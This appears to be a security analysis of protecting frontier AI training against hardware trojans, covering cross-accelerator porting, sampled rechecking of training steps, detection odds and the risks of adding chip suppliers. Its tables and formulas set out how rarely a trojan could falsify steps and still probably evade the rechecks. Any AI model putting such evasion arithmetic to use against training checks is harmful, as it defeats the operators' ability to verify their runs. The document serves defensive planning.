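Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had taken about three days to get one of Anthropic's models working on AMD's MI355X, compared with 6 to 12 months by the usual method. Such work normally occupies dozens of engineers, according to 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026). Claude wrote or converted nearly all the kernels, with little human help. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports the same times.

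A note in the investor material limits the result to prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads the user's text before it answers. This resembles the forward pass of training but leaves out the backward pass, the weight updates and the summing of gradients across thousands of chips. Much of the trouble with mixed training arose in those steps. An account that the Anthropic executive Tom Brown gave in July sounded broader. He said that one engineer had left Claude to work over a weekend and on Monday found a leading model running on AMD's chips, with its performance still climbing (李, in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*). The November investor material is safer to rely on, because a company has good reason to be careful about what it tells investors.

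Finally, the operator has to retune the run. The second cluster's accelerators may have less memory or slower links, in which case the operator has to divide the model differently and change the micro-batches. If the total batch also changes, the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, may have to change too. A sensible test is to start both clusters from the same checkpoint, give them the same text for a few hundred steps and compare the losses. This would catch a kernel with large errors but might miss one with small errors.

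No developer seems to have published how long it took to move a frontier training run from one kind of accelerator to another. If the kernels are already written and the move has been rehearsed, a few hours seems plausible. Without preparation, the old figure of 6 to 12 months may now be too pessimistic, but three days is too optimistic for training. If a trojan halts every accelerator of one make, and the developer's own models run only on that make, the developer will also have no model available to write the kernels after the attack.

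### How many false steps a sample catches

The checking group recalculates randomly chosen steps and compares its results with the main cluster's. If the operator rechecks a fraction *r* of all steps, and a trojan has falsified *c* of them, the chance of missing every false step is

P(miss) = (1 − *r*)ᶜ

Suppose a run has 500,000 steps, a trojan falsifies 0.1% of them and the operator rechecks 1%. About five of the 500 false steps will be in the sample. The chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

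The result is very different if the trojan acts rarely:

| False steps in the run | Chance of catching at least one, rechecking 1% | Rechecking 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

If 1% of training steps are rechecked, a trojan could falsify 68 steps and still be more likely than not to escape detection. A trojan meant to make the model generally worse would probably have to falsify more steps than that, because later training tends to correct a few bad ones.

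These figures assume that a recheck always detects a false step. It may not, because the operator has to tolerate some rounding differences between makes. If rechecks detected only half of the false steps they covered, the chance of missing all 500 would rise from 0.7% to about 8%.

The alarm may also come late. If 0.1% of steps are false and 1% are rechecked, one step in 100,000 is both false and rechecked. On average, the first alarm would come 18 days into a 90-day run. The first false step would typically have happened around step 1,000, so the operator might have to discard nearly all the work up to the alarm. Rechecking 5% of steps would cut the average delay to 3.6 days.

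One mismatch doesn't prove sabotage, because some chips are defective even when their design is sound. The operator can repeat the step on other accelerators of the main cluster's make. If their results are correct, the first chip was probably just defective. If their results contain the same error, the cause is something the chips share, such as a trojan or a software bug.

### Building the checking group

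A group with 1% of the main cluster's computing power takes 100 times as long to run each step, so it can only just keep up if it runs one step in 100. Memory sets a lower limit on the group's size. Fan and colleagues trained their 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. A model of that size needs 56 to 139 accelerators with as much memory as NVIDIA's Rubin, so a group with 1% as many accelerators, or 123, might be barely large enough.

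The group needs the weights from before the step, the training text and the gradient that the main cluster calculated. At two bytes per parameter, the weights and the gradient of a 2-trillion-parameter model take up 4 terabytes each. If the run takes 90 days, a step lasts about 16 seconds and the group starts a new check every 26 minutes. It would then have to receive about 5 gigabytes per second, a small fraction of what one Rubin GPU can send through its NICs. To check how the main cluster updated its weights, the group would also need the running averages, which would add traffic.

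A suitable accelerator that TSMC didn't make is harder to find. Anthropic is helping to design its own inference chip, which Samsung will reportedly manufacture (Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*). That chip could probably recheck the forward pass, but it might lack the memory or the number formats for the rest of a training step. Until it exists, an operator could use older GPUs that Samsung made for NVIDIA, such as the A40. They are much slower, and each has 48 gigabytes of memory, so the group would need several hundred just to hold a 2-trillion-parameter model in training.

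### More software and more people to trust

All three alternatives to a single supplier give an attacker more targets, because every make of accelerator brings its own firmware, drivers, libraries and engineers.

There is good evidence that adding a supplier can add software flaws. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's local memory, and used it to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. It affected some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but the researchers did not find it in NVIDIA's. The same year, Wiz, another security company, found a flaw in NVIDIA's container software that let a program escape its isolated environment and take control of the server. An operator with both AMD and NVIDIA accelerators has to keep up with security flaws in both companies' products. Since such flaws turn up regularly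 and nobody has publicly found a foundry-level trojan in an AI chip, adding a supplier purely to prevent leaks could easily do more harm than good.

The evidence about staff is weaker. Amazon says its chip engineers and Anthropic's are in contact almost every day, on everything from low-level optimisation to the design of future chips. An engineer who knows in detail how a customer's training uses a chip is better placed to design a trigger for a trojan in it, though this contact doesn't mean anyone at Amazon can read Claude's weights. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into its business, but the concern is competition, not sabotage.

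A developer who rents Trainium from Amazon and TPUs from Google also depends on a different cloud company for each kind of chip, including the people who run that company's buildings and networks. Anthropic has begun leasing its own data centres to depend less on these companies, but its partners will manage the sites, so outside staff will still have access.

New kernels also have to be defended. If an AI model writes nearly all of them with little human help, there may be a lot of code that no engineer has read closely. A mistake in that code could cause false alarms in the checking group or spoil a run after a takeover.

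The added software and staff generally create more risk in a mixed cluster than in separate ones. In a mixed cluster, every supplier's drivers run on machines that share one training network, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in any of them gains access to the network used by the whole run. If the clusters are separate, an attacker who breaks into one gets only what is stored there, provided that the clusters don't share administrator accounts or passwords.

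A checking group is the easiest to isolate. It must read the whole model, but it only needs to send back one bit per check to report a match or mismatch, and the supplier's engineers have no reason to log in. Over 5,000 checks, a trojan in the group could leak at most 5,000 bits through these replies, or 625 bytes of a 4-terabyte model.
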